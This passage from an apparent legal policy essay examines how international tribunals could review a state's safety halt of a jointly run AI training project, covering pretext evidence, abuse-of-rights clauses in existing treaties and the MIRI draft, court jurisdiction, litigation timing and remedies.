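If an AI treaty contains nothing like Article 18, a tribunal would probably start from the ICJ's 2023 test and put the burden of proof on the eight. The European court does not generally assign the burden to either side, and it asks governments for documents on its own initiative. But the eight would have better evidence than a prisoner. Their own engineers worked on the joint run, and if they had access to the last saved copy of the model, they could repeat the test. A different result would not prove that the government had lied, but it would show what the government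 could have learned from a review.

Doubt about motive also has different consequences for a safety halt. A court that is unsure why a government has jailed an opponent has reason to worry about the prisoner's liberty, whereas wrongly discouraging a halt could endanger people who are not parties to the case.

This is a reason to prefer Taylor's question of whether the state would have acted the same way without the improper reason. Suppose that a government mainly wanted to help its developer, but would have stopped the run anyway on its testers' advice. The halt would be improper under the predominant-purpose test but not under Taylor's question. The second result is more sensible, because the danger alone would have led the government to halt the run.

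The judgment's treatment of time applies well here. Suppose the testers found and fixed the fault on day 20, but the government kept the run stopped until its own developer had caught up. The halt would be sincere for the first 20 days but not for the other 70, which cost the eight $1.4 billion.

### The signs of a pretext

Without a confession, a tribunal would have to rely on signs like these.

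| Sign | Why it suggests a pretext | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The halt comes just as the joint model overtakes the national developer's | Delay is worth most to the developer at that point | More capable models are more likely to give worrying results |
| The state lets its own developer's comparable run continue | A real fear should cover both runs | The danger comes from a training method that only the joint run uses |
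| The state refuses a joint review | Reviewers might find the evidence weak | The testers relied on secret intelligence |
| The state makes demands unrelated to safety, such as a larger share of revenue | It is charging a price for ending the halt | An official raised an old grievance in the same talks without making it a condition |

Demands unrelated to safety are probably the strongest sign of a pretext, since a government that fears a model has little reason to lift the halt in exchange for a concession. Lo Giacco mentions European cases in which the authorities detained businessmen until they sold their companies to the state. Timing is the weakest sign, because danger and commercial advantage both grow as a model improves.

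The example halt has the second and third signs. The facts don't show whether the timing was suspicious, and the government has made no known demand.

Judges can combine signs of pretext that prove little separately. In *Sytnyk v. Ukraine*, decided in April 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found that the main purpose of a prosecution was to attack the applicant's integrity, although the government said it was to fight corruption. The court based this finding on "cumulative circumstances", according to the summary in its document *Article 18*.

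### How much the signs prove

An example with invented numbers shows how several signs together can be evidence of pretext. It assumes that 20% of halts are pretexts, and that each sign appears in 70% of pretexts and 15% of sincere halts. It also assumes that, among halts of the same kind, one sign does not make another more likely. Out of 1,000 halts, 200 would be pretexts and 800 sincere.

| Signs present | Pretexts showing them | Sincere halts showing them | Chance of pretext |
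|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One | 140 | 120 | 54% |
| Two | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| Three | about 69 | about 3 | 96% |

With one sign, the chance of a pretext is 140 ÷ (140 + 120), or 54%. That barely meets a standard of more likely than not, and a tribunal that relied on it would be wrong in almost half of its findings of pretext. With two signs, the chance is 84%, which easily meets that standard. The ICJ has never attached a percentage to "compelling", so whether 84% qualifies is a matter of opinion. It is well short of near-certainty, since about one finding in six would be against a sincere government.

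The 84% also depends on assumptions that favour the eight. One innocent fact could explain both signs in the example. If the government had secret intelligence that only the joint run was dangerous, it would have a reason both to leave its own developer alone and to refuse a review. If half of the sincere halts showing the first sign also showed the second, the chance of a pretext would be only 62%.

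A tribunal must also count missing signs. If it established that the timing was unremarkable and that the government had made no unrelated demand, the chance of a pretext would fall from 84% to about 40% on the original assumptions, and the eight would no longer meet even the lowest standard.

The starting figure matters just as much. If only 5% of halts were pretexts, two signs would give a 53% chance that this one was. The presumption of good faith works rather like a low starting figure, because it makes judges ask for more evidence before they find that a government acted in bad faith. The eight would therefore do better to use the same two facts to argue that the halt did not fit its aim than to ask a tribunal to find that the government had lied.

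### The risk of deterring honest halts

Even when judges are careful, the fear of being wrongly found to have acted in bad faith may delay an honest halt. Sceptics also argue that bad-faith review lets too much politics into law and provokes more backlash than compliance, according to the University of Oxford's description of a research project on the subject.

On the invented figures, if a tribunal condemned every halt that showed one particular sign, such as refusing a review, an honest government would face a 15% chance of a wrong finding. If it had to repay the full $1.8 billion, its expected liability would be $270 million, which gives a rough idea of the deterrent. A tribunal that required two particular signs would condemn only 2.25% of sincere halts, reducing the expected liability to about $40 million, and would still catch 49% of the pretexts.

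An honest government can reduce the risk further, because it controls most of the signs of pretext and can avoid them without delaying the halt. The deterrent would be strongest where secrecy rules out a joint review, so a tribunal has good reason to hesitate before treating a refusal to allow one as proof of pretext.

Without any review, a member would risk little by calling a false halt. In the calculation, the other members can assume that four warnings in five are sincere. If the share of pretexts rose to half, they would have good reason to doubt every warning, including a genuine one, and some would refuse to give anyone a halt right in the first place. In *The "Anti-Deference" Device*, Kahn similarly argues that reluctance to call out bad faith endangers a human rights treaty system as much as too little respect for honest differences between states.

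The case for review is stronger if the tribunal demands convincing evidence and gives the government the benefit of the doubt in the first days. A leader who believes that a model is about to escape control is unlikely to hold back because of a small chance of losing a lawsuit. The main danger is that even a small legal risk might deter a halt when the warnings are ambiguous.

### What the government knew at the time

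A tribunal would hear the case months or years later, when everyone knew what had happened to the model, and it would have to ignore that knowledge. If the joint run resumed and proved harmless, this would not show that the halt was insincere, because a successful precaution and an unnecessary one can look the same afterwards. If engineers later found a real danger, the discovery could show that the test result was worth taking seriously, but the purpose of the halt would still have been improper if the government had never believed in the danger.

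What officials know changes during a halt. On the first day, the government may have one alarming result and an hour to decide. By day 30, it has had time to repeat the test, examine its own developer's model and ask other experts. A tribunal should judge each decision to continue the halt by what officials knew, or could easily have found out, when they made it.

Proving pretext requires reliable records from the time of the halt. To help secure them, the treaty could require the halting state to deposit a sealed file with a neutral official within 24 hours. The file would contain the test result, the advice that officials received and whatever they knew about comparable runs at home. No one would open it unless a dispute arose, so the duty would not slow the halt or expose secrets to the other members. The state could add new evidence each week, but it could not replace the reasons it gave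 on the first day.

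## Treaties that provide for review of abuse

If an AI treaty does not mention abuse, the eight complaining states must either persuade a tribunal that international law forbids it or find a broken obligation to which they can tie a claim of bad faith. Negotiators could make both unnecessary by writing a rule against abuse into the treaty. Earlier treaties have such rules for the use of the sea and for surprise inspections of chemical sites, and a 2025 draft treaty on AI has a rule against pretexts.

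### Article 300 of the Law of the Sea Convention

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives states rights over the waters off their coasts and freedoms on the high seas. Article 300, in the United Nations' *Part XVI General Provisions*, requires states to fulfil their obligations in good faith and to use the rights, jurisdiction and freedoms in the convention "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right". The article does not define abuse, so judges must still choose between improper purpose and the other tests.

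The second requirement would help the eight a great deal. A treaty with its own version of Article 300 would contain an express obligation not to abuse the halt right, which would meet the ICJ's 1988 objection about good faith. The eight could rely on that obligation without first showing that the halting state had failed to supply computing power or broken some other duty.

The halting state would probably respond by citing the case of the *Louisa*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Spain detained it in a Spanish port in 2006 during a criminal investigation into damage to underwater heritage and possession of weapons. Saint Vincent sued at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) under five articles on subjects such as the freedom of the high seas and the investigation of foreign vessels. The judges held that none of them could support a claim about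 the detention.

That left Article 300, but the judges in ITLOS's *The M/V "Louisa" Case* (2013) ruled that a state cannot invoke the article on its own. It becomes relevant only when a state abuses a right that the convention recognises. ITLOS also noted that Saint Vincent had raised the article too late, after the written stage of the case had closed. Judge Bouguetaia (2013) criticised this approach because he thought Spain had undoubtedly violated the human rights of the people it arrested. The judges remarked that states must respect human rights, but found that they had no jurisdiction over the case.

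The *Louisa* rule would do the eight little harm, because they would invoke the abuse article together with the halt clause, and a halt right is plainly one the treaty recognises. Saint Vincent's mistake over timing is a more useful warning. The eight should include the abuse claim in their first filing, even if they begin by alleging a plain breach.

The tribunal returned to Article 300 in 2019, in a case about the *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts at sea. Italy had ordered its seizure in 1998 as part of a smuggling and tax investigation. The judges found that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs laws to the ship's business on the high seas. Panama argued that a wilful breach of that freedom automatically breached Article 300 too, but the judges held that a state alleging bad faith has to prove it separately. Panama won compensation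 anyway, so its Article 300 claim only added something harder to prove. An abuse article is therefore most valuable to a state that has no ordinary breach to complain of.

In the Chagos arbitration, the tribunal applied good faith without ruling on abuse. In April 2010 the United Kingdom declared a marine protected area around the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean and stopped commercial fishing there. Mauritius, which claimed the islands, argued that conservation was a pretext for preventing the exiled islanders from returning. It also relied on the United Kingdom's 1965 promises to preserve Mauritian fishing rights and to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence.

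The tribunal ruled for Mauritius in 2015. One article of the convention makes a state's sovereignty over its coastal waters subject to "other rules of international law". The tribunal held that these rules include good faith, and that good faith covered the 1965 promises. Another article requires "due regard" for other states' rights. British officials had consulted the United States carefully because it has a military base on one of the islands, but they had consulted Mauritius much less. Having found these breaches, the tribunal did not decide whether the United Kingdom had an improper purpose.

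It would therefore be useful to add a duty of due regard to a halt clause. The eight could then challenge the refusal of a joint review without proving why the government refused. They would still have a harder case than Mauritius, because the United Kingdom faced no emergency when it created the marine reserve and could have kept talking for another year. A tribunal would have to allow a halting state to act first and consult later.

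### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than Article 300 by naming a body to review abuse. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. As with a halt right, one state can use this power alone and at short notice because it suspects a danger. A government could also misuse it to embarrass a rival or to see inside the rival's factories.

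The state that asks for an inspection must supply the information behind its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests, "care being taken to avoid abuse". The convention's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all members, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to agree. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

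After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request was within its scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether that state should bear some of the costs. The Council considers abuse separately from violations, so a state whose suspicion turns out to be wrong has not necessarily abused its right. An AI treaty would also need to keep these questions separate.

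Both states may take part in this later review, and Article IX excludes their votes only at the first stage. This is a small flaw in a body of 41 members, where decisions of substance generally need 28 votes and one government's vote seldom changes the result. It would be much larger in a project with nine members.

No state has tested these provisions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*). No request appears to have followed. A legal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argued that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, when they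 instead bombed Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

Members may have held back some requests for fear that they would be found abusive, but there is little evidence of this. OPCW points out that members have instead asked for other kinds of mission in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Governments may have found these less confrontational. Without any requests, the Council has never had to decide what "abusive" means, and the article does not define it. Negotiators who copied the procedure into an AI treaty would be adopting a design that looks sensible on paper but is untested in practice.

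### The test-ban treaty's penalties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, would also let members request inspections, but it is not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council voted for it, and they would have 96 hours to decide.

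The test-ban treaty is more specific about penalties. If the Council rejected a request as frivolous or abusive, or ended an inspection for that reason, it could charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council. The requesting and inspected states could join all the Council's discussions about the inspection but could not vote, which avoids the gap in the chemical weapons treaty.

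Requiring 30 votes in advance makes sense for an inspection but would make a halt right useless. The chemical weapons model, in which the state goes ahead unless the others stop it, is closer to what an AI project needs, but it is riskier for halts than for inspections. A challenge inspection normally lasts no more than 84 hours, so an unjustified one does limited damage, and most governments on the Council have no stake in the result. In the example, the three-quarters formula would allow seven votes out of nine to block the halt within 12 hours. Eight governments would have a financial reason to cast those votes, and some might convince themselves that the warning was false.

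An AI treaty would do better to adopt the later review without the early vote. Members could lose control of the system if they overrode an honest halt, which is worse than the money they would lose by letting a dishonest one run for a week.

Suspending the halt right would be a fitting punishment for a government that had abused it, but it has a similar drawback, because that government might be the only one to notice the next danger. A milder penalty would require a second member to countersign any halt the government ordered during the following year. A government with a genuine warning should be able to persuade at least one of the other eight members.

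### The MIRI draft

The closest thing to a written abuse clause for AI is in the draft treaty from MIRI, an AI safety organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes the full text and a commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and calls for states to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe to do so.

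Article XII of the draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of computer chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A state could easily misuse the power to bomb another country's data centre on suspicion, and the draft limits that power in several ways.

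A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate. The state may not use it as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the state must publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the targets, sets the conditions for stopping, and commits the state to stop once those conditions are met. The Executive Council then reviews every action, even if no one has complained. Under Article XI, any member may also complain that another has misused Protective Actions. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

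Much of this would suit a halt. The two-page statement in the example would be inadequate if it did not say what had to happen before the run could resume, and a government waiting for its own developer to catch up would find that condition awkward to write. Five days is also short compared with a 90-day halt. Another advantage of automatic review is that nobody has to accuse an ally of bad faith to start it.

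Protective Actions target a state or company that is breaking the treaty, whereas halting a shared laboratory stops lawful work that the halting state helped to approve and pay for. Such a halt may be justified when nobody has done anything wrong, so evidence of a violation cannot be the test for it. The draft's list of pretexts omits commercial advantage, though its rule that actions are "strictly limited to preventing ASI development or deployment" would prohibit actions taken for that purpose. A project like MacAskill's could hardly exist under this treaty, which prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

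Two other provisions in the draft are closer to a halt right. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either may withhold it. The draft does not require them to give reasons, so this works much like an unconditional clause, except that it stops a run before it begins. Once a run is under way, the treaty's international technical body, rather than an individual state, can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The United States or China could veto the pause.

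The review procedure has a serious weakness because a Council member accused of misuse could block a finding against itself. Under Article III, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a finding of misuse is not proactive. But MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as governing by "unanimous consensus", and none of the articles on review bars a state from judging its own conduct. If the United States disabled a Chinese data centre on a false pretext, the Council could condemn the act only if the United States agreed.

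The review would therefore mainly bind members without a seat on the Council. The United States and China could together find that Japan or Germany had misused a Protective Action, but neither could obtain a finding against the other. The draft's challenge inspections have the same problem. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the chemical weapons treaty, where it takes 31 governments to stop an inspection, but in their draft either Council member can stop one alone.

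They chose consensus because they think that no agreement will work without both countries, and that neither is likely to accept being outvoted on its own security. Their view is probably realistic. Another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member Council that decides most matters by majority. A state accused of misusing its powers could lose a vote there. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and they would have to accept not having the veto they are used to.

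### Wording for an AI treaty

An abuse clause for a joint project would have to state the purpose of the halt right, define abuse, name a reviewer and bar the halting state from voting on its own case. The following text is invented.

1. A member may suspend training to keep the project's AI systems under the members' joint control, whether the threat comes from a person, a state or the systems themselves.
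2. A member abuses this right if it would not have begun or continued the suspension without some other purpose, such as commercial advantage.
3. A member that allows comparable training to continue in its own territory must give a reason connected with the purpose in paragraph 1. If it gives none, the reviewers may presume an abuse.
4. Five independent experts shall review every suspension that lasts longer than seven days. Their review shall not delay or interrupt it.
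5. The suspending member shall have no vote on the choice of experts for that review, on their findings or on the members' response.

The first paragraph of the clause would settle what a kill switch is for, but it would also exclude some honest halts. If testers discovered that the model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the clause would not cover a halt, because the project would still be fully under its members' control. Negotiators could add "or to prevent mass casualties", but each addition that protects more honest halts also gives a dishonest government another respectable purpose to cite.

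Paragraph 2 adopts Taylor's test for mixed motives. The word "continued" extends it to a halt that began honestly but outlasted the danger.

In the example, paragraph 3 would probably decide the case. It would require the government to explain why its own developer carried on, rather than leaving the burden of proof on the eight. The government could state an innocent reason in a sentence, and the reviewers could check it. Without such a reason, it would have to produce other evidence of its good faith.

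Choosing the reviewers is harder. The chemical weapons treaty leaves the early decision to governments outside the dispute, but in a nine-member project, all the other members lose money when one calls a halt. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave no member to decide. This is the main reason to use outside experts, whatever role a court may have later. Some governments will refuse to let outsiders judge a matter of national security, but they may be more willing if the experts cannot lift the halt and are asked only about its purpose, not about how much danger is tolerable.

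The members should choose a pool of experts and give them security clearance before any emergency. By May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 members of the chemical weapons treaty had not designated the points where inspectors could enter their territory, 28 years after the treaty came into force. Under that treaty, an inspected state may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty, but the inspectors' report must assess how much access the state gave them. The experts in an AI project could also report on their access, so that a government could protect its intelligence sources without hiding how much it had withheld.

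If governments insisted on voting instead, excluding the halting state from the vote would not be enough. With votes weighted as MacAskill proposes, the United States would hold 52% of the total, so if the Netherlands halted, the United States alone would decide whether the Dutch had abused their right. The review would need to give each member one vote. Requiring six of the remaining eight members to find abuse would prevent a bare majority from condemning an unpopular halt. The United States might object that the smaller founders could then condemn an American halt, but they could never do so if the United States voted on its own halt with its 52%.

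## Jurisdiction, timing and remedies

Independent experts could report that a halt was an abuse, but only a court or tribunal could bind the halting state with a judgment. The court or tribunal would first need that state's consent.

### Consent before and after a halt

States can agree to send an existing dispute to a court by signing a special agreement, as Hungary and Slovakia did over the Danube dams in April 1993. A state can also consent after it has been sued. Djibouti sued France in January 2006 without any basis for jurisdiction and invited it to accept the case, which France did that summer. The halting state could consent in either way, but it would probably refuse if it expected to lose.

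A compromissory clause is safer for the other members because the state consents before anyone knows which state will halt which activity. North Macedonia could sue Greece because their 1995 accord contained such a clause. The usual wording covers disputes about the "interpretation or application" of the treaty, which would let a tribunal decide whether the halt clause covered the halt and whether the state had performed the treaty in good faith. That wording might not cover a separate claim that general international law forbids abuse of rights. Negotiators could cover it by adding "including any claim that a member has used a right under this treaty in bad faith".

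The clause could name an arbitral tribunal instead of the ICJ. The members could then choose arbitrators with security clearance, hold closed hearings and set their own deadlines. They could also let companies and the project itself take part, whereas only states can appear in contentious cases before the ICJ. Under the plan that Forethought published, companies could buy equity in the project and the project would own the models, so both would lose money in a halt.

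The 1971 agreement of Intelsat, the model for that plan, sent legal disputes to an arbitration tribunal of three. MacAskill's draft treaty has no such provision, but he intends the treaty only as an interim arrangement, to be replaced by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. If negotiators left the disputes clause for the permanent treaty, the project might have no tribunal during the years when a halt would matter most.

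### The likely members and the International Court

A state can also make a standing declaration that it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done so. Australia relied on these declarations to sue Japan over whaling. The table covers MacAskill's nine founders and China, which he would encourage to join later. It combines the entries in Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, which the Dutch government last updated in March 2026, with a 2025 list from Verdragenbank, the same database under its Dutch name.

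| State | Standing declaration | Limits that could affect a halt case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | |
| China | No | |
| South Korea | No | |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes Commonwealth states; requires six months' written notice |
| Canada | Yes | Excludes Commonwealth states; requires six months' written notice |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes connected with military uses of its territory |
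| Australia | Yes | None obvious |
| Japan | Yes | None obvious |
| Netherlands | Yes | None obvious |
| New Zealand | Yes | None obvious |

The United States had a declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction until 1986, but ended it after Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels there. It can still appear before the court under a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction, as it did against Iran.

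Nine founders make 36 possible pairs of opponents. Fifteen are ruled out because they include the United States or South Korea, and the Commonwealth exclusions remove another five, such as Canada against Australia. That leaves 16 pairs in which one founder could sue the other. In six of these, one side is the United Kingdom or Canada, which can insist on six months' notice, so a 90-day halt would end before anyone could file the case.

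Whether a case could be brought would therefore depend on which state halted the run. Six of the others could sue if Germany stopped it, but none could if South Korea did. Germany might object, however, that the data centre also served its armed forces.

Declarations are also easy to change. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan have all reserved the right to amend theirs with immediate effect. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes about its fisheries enforcement in part of the Atlantic, and ten months later it seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, and in 1998 the ICJ held that the exclusion left it without jurisdiction. A government planning a dubious halt could first exclude disputes about it in the same way. It could not escape a compromissory clause as quickly, because it would have to leave the treaty first.

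### When the treaty is silent

If the agreement has no disputes clause, the complaining states would need another treaty that gives the ICJ jurisdiction. Old US commercial treaties with Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea do this, much like the 1955 treaty on which Iran relied. In *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), the ICJ read "commerce" in the 1955 treaty to include financial operations as well as trade in goods. It also required an actual impediment to commerce between the two countries' territories.

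If South Korea halted the run, the United States might argue that the halt had interfered with trade in computing services between the two countries. This claim would be a poor substitute for a case about the halt itself, because the other seven members could not join it and the judges would decide only whether South Korea had broken a commercial treaty, whatever its reasons for stopping the run.

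The UN General Assembly could instead ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which does not require the halting state's consent. The opinion would not bind that state, and the eight would need to win a vote in an assembly where most governments have no share in the project.

### Trade panels without an appeal court

All World Trade Organization (WTO) members have accepted compulsory dispute settlement, so a trade panel would not need new consent from South Korea or the United States. But a panel can hear only claims under the WTO's own agreements. The eight would have to challenge the halt as a restriction on trade, perhaps on the supply of computing services, and the halting state would invoke the security exception.

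Even a panel victory might have no legal effect, because the losing state can appeal to the WTO Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. Howse reports in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration continued the block that began under Trump. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits to the empty Appellate Body, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

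On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that the United States refused again, arguing that the appeal judges had created new rights and obligations. The United States had counted 56 examples of this between 2000 and 2019. A government with that complaint would hardly welcome a tribunal finding an unwritten limit on a halt right.

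Some WTO members, including Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators in the meantime, but the United States has not. In October 2026, WTO members also discussed making panel reports final. The wider reform talks have produced many ideas but so far offer little prospect of agreement (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026).

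Restoring appeals would not solve the remedy problem. A state that loses a WTO case is asked to bring its measure into line with the rules from then on, and normally owes no compensation for past losses. The United States had 13 months to comply with the 1998 shrimp ruling. If a state had already ended a 90-day halt, it would have no measure left to change.

### Years of litigation against 90 days

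The times below run to the month of the main ruling, counted both from the month of the disputed act and from the month the case began.

| Case | Disputed act | Case began | Ruling | Time from act | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros | May 1989 | July 1993 | September 1997 | 8 years 4 months | 4 years 2 months |
| Interim Accord | April 2008 | November 2008 | December 2011 | 3 years 8 months | 3 years 1 month |
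| Whaling in the Antarctic | November 2005 | May 2010 | March 2014 | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
| US–Shrimp | May 1996 | October 1996 | October 1998 | 2 years 5 months | 2 years |

Even the shrimp case, the quickest of the four, took about eight times as long as the example halt, counting only the time after the complaint. Objections to jurisdiction can add years. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel, and the judges scheduled hearings on Germany's preliminary objections for September 2026, two and a half years after filing and before any argument on the merits (United Nations, *ICJ Hearings on Germany's Preliminary Objections in Nicaragua v. Germany*, 2026).

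AI develops much faster than a court case proceeds. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, this length would double ten times during a three-year case, growing about 1,000-fold, and nobody would still have reason to use the model the judges were ruling on.

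International judges can work faster when a treaty requires it. The Law of the Sea Convention lets a state ask for the quick release of a detained ship, and the tribunal's rules allow only a few weeks for the whole procedure. In 1997 the tribunal ordered the release of a tanker, the *Saiga*, 21 days after the application. It could act this quickly because it only had to decide whether the ship should leave on payment of a reasonable bond, and could leave the legality of the arrest for later.

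An AI treaty could separate the issues in the same way. Within 30 days, a tribunal could decide whether the halting state had given a reason the clause allows and had let cleared experts see the evidence. A decision on day 30 would leave 60 days of the example halt, worth $1.2 billion to the other members. The tribunal could consider the state's motive later, at a full hearing.

### What a tribunal could order

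Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, offer assurances, if the circumstances require them, that it will not repeat the act, and make full reparation. Courts usually begin by declaring that the state broke the law.

An order to stop would be useless after 90 days. If the halt continued, the state might avoid such an order by leaving the treaty. Iran asked the ICJ to make the United States end its measures against Iranian companies, but the United States had denounced the 1955 treaty in October 2018, while the case was pending, and the treaty lapsed a year later. The ICJ refused because a duty to cease exists only while the broken obligation is in force. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends for withdrawal, a halting state could leave the treaty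 long before judgment. It would still owe compensation for what it did as a member.

Tribunals seldom order assurances of non-repetition, because they presume that a state will not repeat conduct that has been ruled unlawful. The ICJ gave this reason when it declined North Macedonia's request to order Greece not to object again. The presumption is less convincing for a state that has called three suspicious halts in a row.

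Satisfaction, the remedy for injuries that cannot be measured in money, usually provides very little. Iran wanted a formal apology, but the Court thought its finding of wrongdoing was enough. It also left each side to pay its own legal costs.

One form of reparation is restitution, which restores the situation that existed before the breach. The halting state cannot give back the 90 days, but it could supply extra computing power so that the project catches up sooner. The eight might prefer this to cash if chips were scarce. They could not expect a tribunal to make the national developer stop for 90 days as a punishment, because reparation is meant to repair the injury.

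### The price of a lost season

In 1928, in a later ruling on the nitrate factory at Chorzów, the Permanent Court held that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The eight would claim $1.8 billion, based on $20 million a day for 90 days. They would probably get less, because the ICJ compensates only losses with a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" to the breach.

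Suppose the tribunal found that the first 20 days of the halt were honest, and only the rest were a breach. Suppose too that the project could have rented out its idle chips for $6 million a day, and that the other members would have paused the run for 14 of the remaining days anyway to repeat the test. Each finding reduces the claim:

| Finding added | Days that count | Loss per day | Compensation |
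|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | $20 million | $1.8 billion |
| The first 20 days were lawful | 70 | $20 million | $1.4 billion |
| The project could have rented out its chips | 70 | $14 million | $980 million |
| The members would have paused for 14 days anyway | 56 | $14 million | $784 million |

The eight would also have to prove the $20 million. Rent on a data centre and wages for idle engineers are easy to document, but lost profits are harder. The eight would have to show that the model would have worked, that customers would have paid for it, and that those payments were lost rather than delayed by three months. Some of the delay might even have helped, if engineers used it to improve the training method.

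The project's largest loss may be its lead over rivals, which is also the hardest loss to price. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day halt would use up about two-fifths of that lead. If METR's trend held, rival models would be able to complete tasks about 1.8 times as long by the end of the halt as at its start. A tribunal can award compensation for financial damage, including lost profits, but it has no obvious way to put a dollar value on a strategic advantage.

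Judges do not always require exact figures. In February 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for an invasion and occupation, setting overall sums for kinds of damage that nobody could count precisely. But Congo had claimed over $11 billion and waited more than 22 years after filing the case. Even the reduced claim of $784 million would be more than twice that award.

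Compensation also takes extra time. Iran waited six years and nine months for its judgment. The Court then gave the two countries 24 months to agree on an amount, after which either could ask for another round of written argument.

### An order to resume training

A court can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. The ICJ held in 2001 that its provisional measures are binding, and it can order them quickly. Ukraine sued Russia there two days after the 2022 invasion, and 18 days later the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations.

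To order provisional measures, the ICJ requires an apparent basis for jurisdiction, a plausible right, a link between that right and the measure requested, and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The eight would have trouble with the last condition, because judges generally treat financial loss as reparable by compensation. They would do better to plead the loss of their lead over rivals, which no later payment could restore. The halting state would answer that a system which escaped human control could not be recalled.

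Faced with those two claims, a court would almost certainly leave the halt in place, because judges with three weeks to decide could not establish whether the model was safe. In 1999 the Law of the Sea tribunal considered a similar dispute over whether Japan's experimental fishing endangered the southern bluefin tuna. It could not settle the science, so it called for "prudence and caution" and restricted the fishing. An order to resume training would instead require a state to accept a risk it said it feared.

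Judges are also reluctant to grant the final remedy in advance. In 1927 the Permanent Court refused to order an early payment for the Chorzów factory because Germany was in effect asking for an interim judgment on part of its claim. The eight could face the same objection, since resuming the run is nearly everything they want. Their case might also fail after a court has granted interim measures. In the tuna dispute, an arbitral tribunal decided a year after the measures were ordered that it had no jurisdiction, and revoked them. Ukraine lost the main part of its case on jurisdiction two years after winning its order. Fishermen can resume fishing after such a reversal, but it would be too late to undo a completed training run that went wrong.

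The eight should therefore ask for less than an order to resume. A court could order the halting state to preserve the test result and its internal records, and order all sides to keep the last saved copy of the model. It could ask the parties to let cleared experts repeat the test, and might require the halting state to pause its own developer's comparable run until the experts report. Unlike an order to resume, these measures would make sense whether the danger was real or invented. If the court issued the order on day 18 and the review took ten days, a clean result on day 28 would put heavy pressure on the halting state to lift the halt, with 62 days and $1.24 billion still at stake.

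### Whether a late declaration is worth having

Sceptics argue that a declaration years after the halt changes nothing. The developer has kept its 90 days, and the government that ordered the halt may have left office. In 1963 the ICJ refused to rule on a claim about the former British Cameroons because the territory's status had changed permanently and a judgment could have no practical effect. A claim for compensation would prevent a dispute over a halt from becoming moot, but the ruling would come no sooner.

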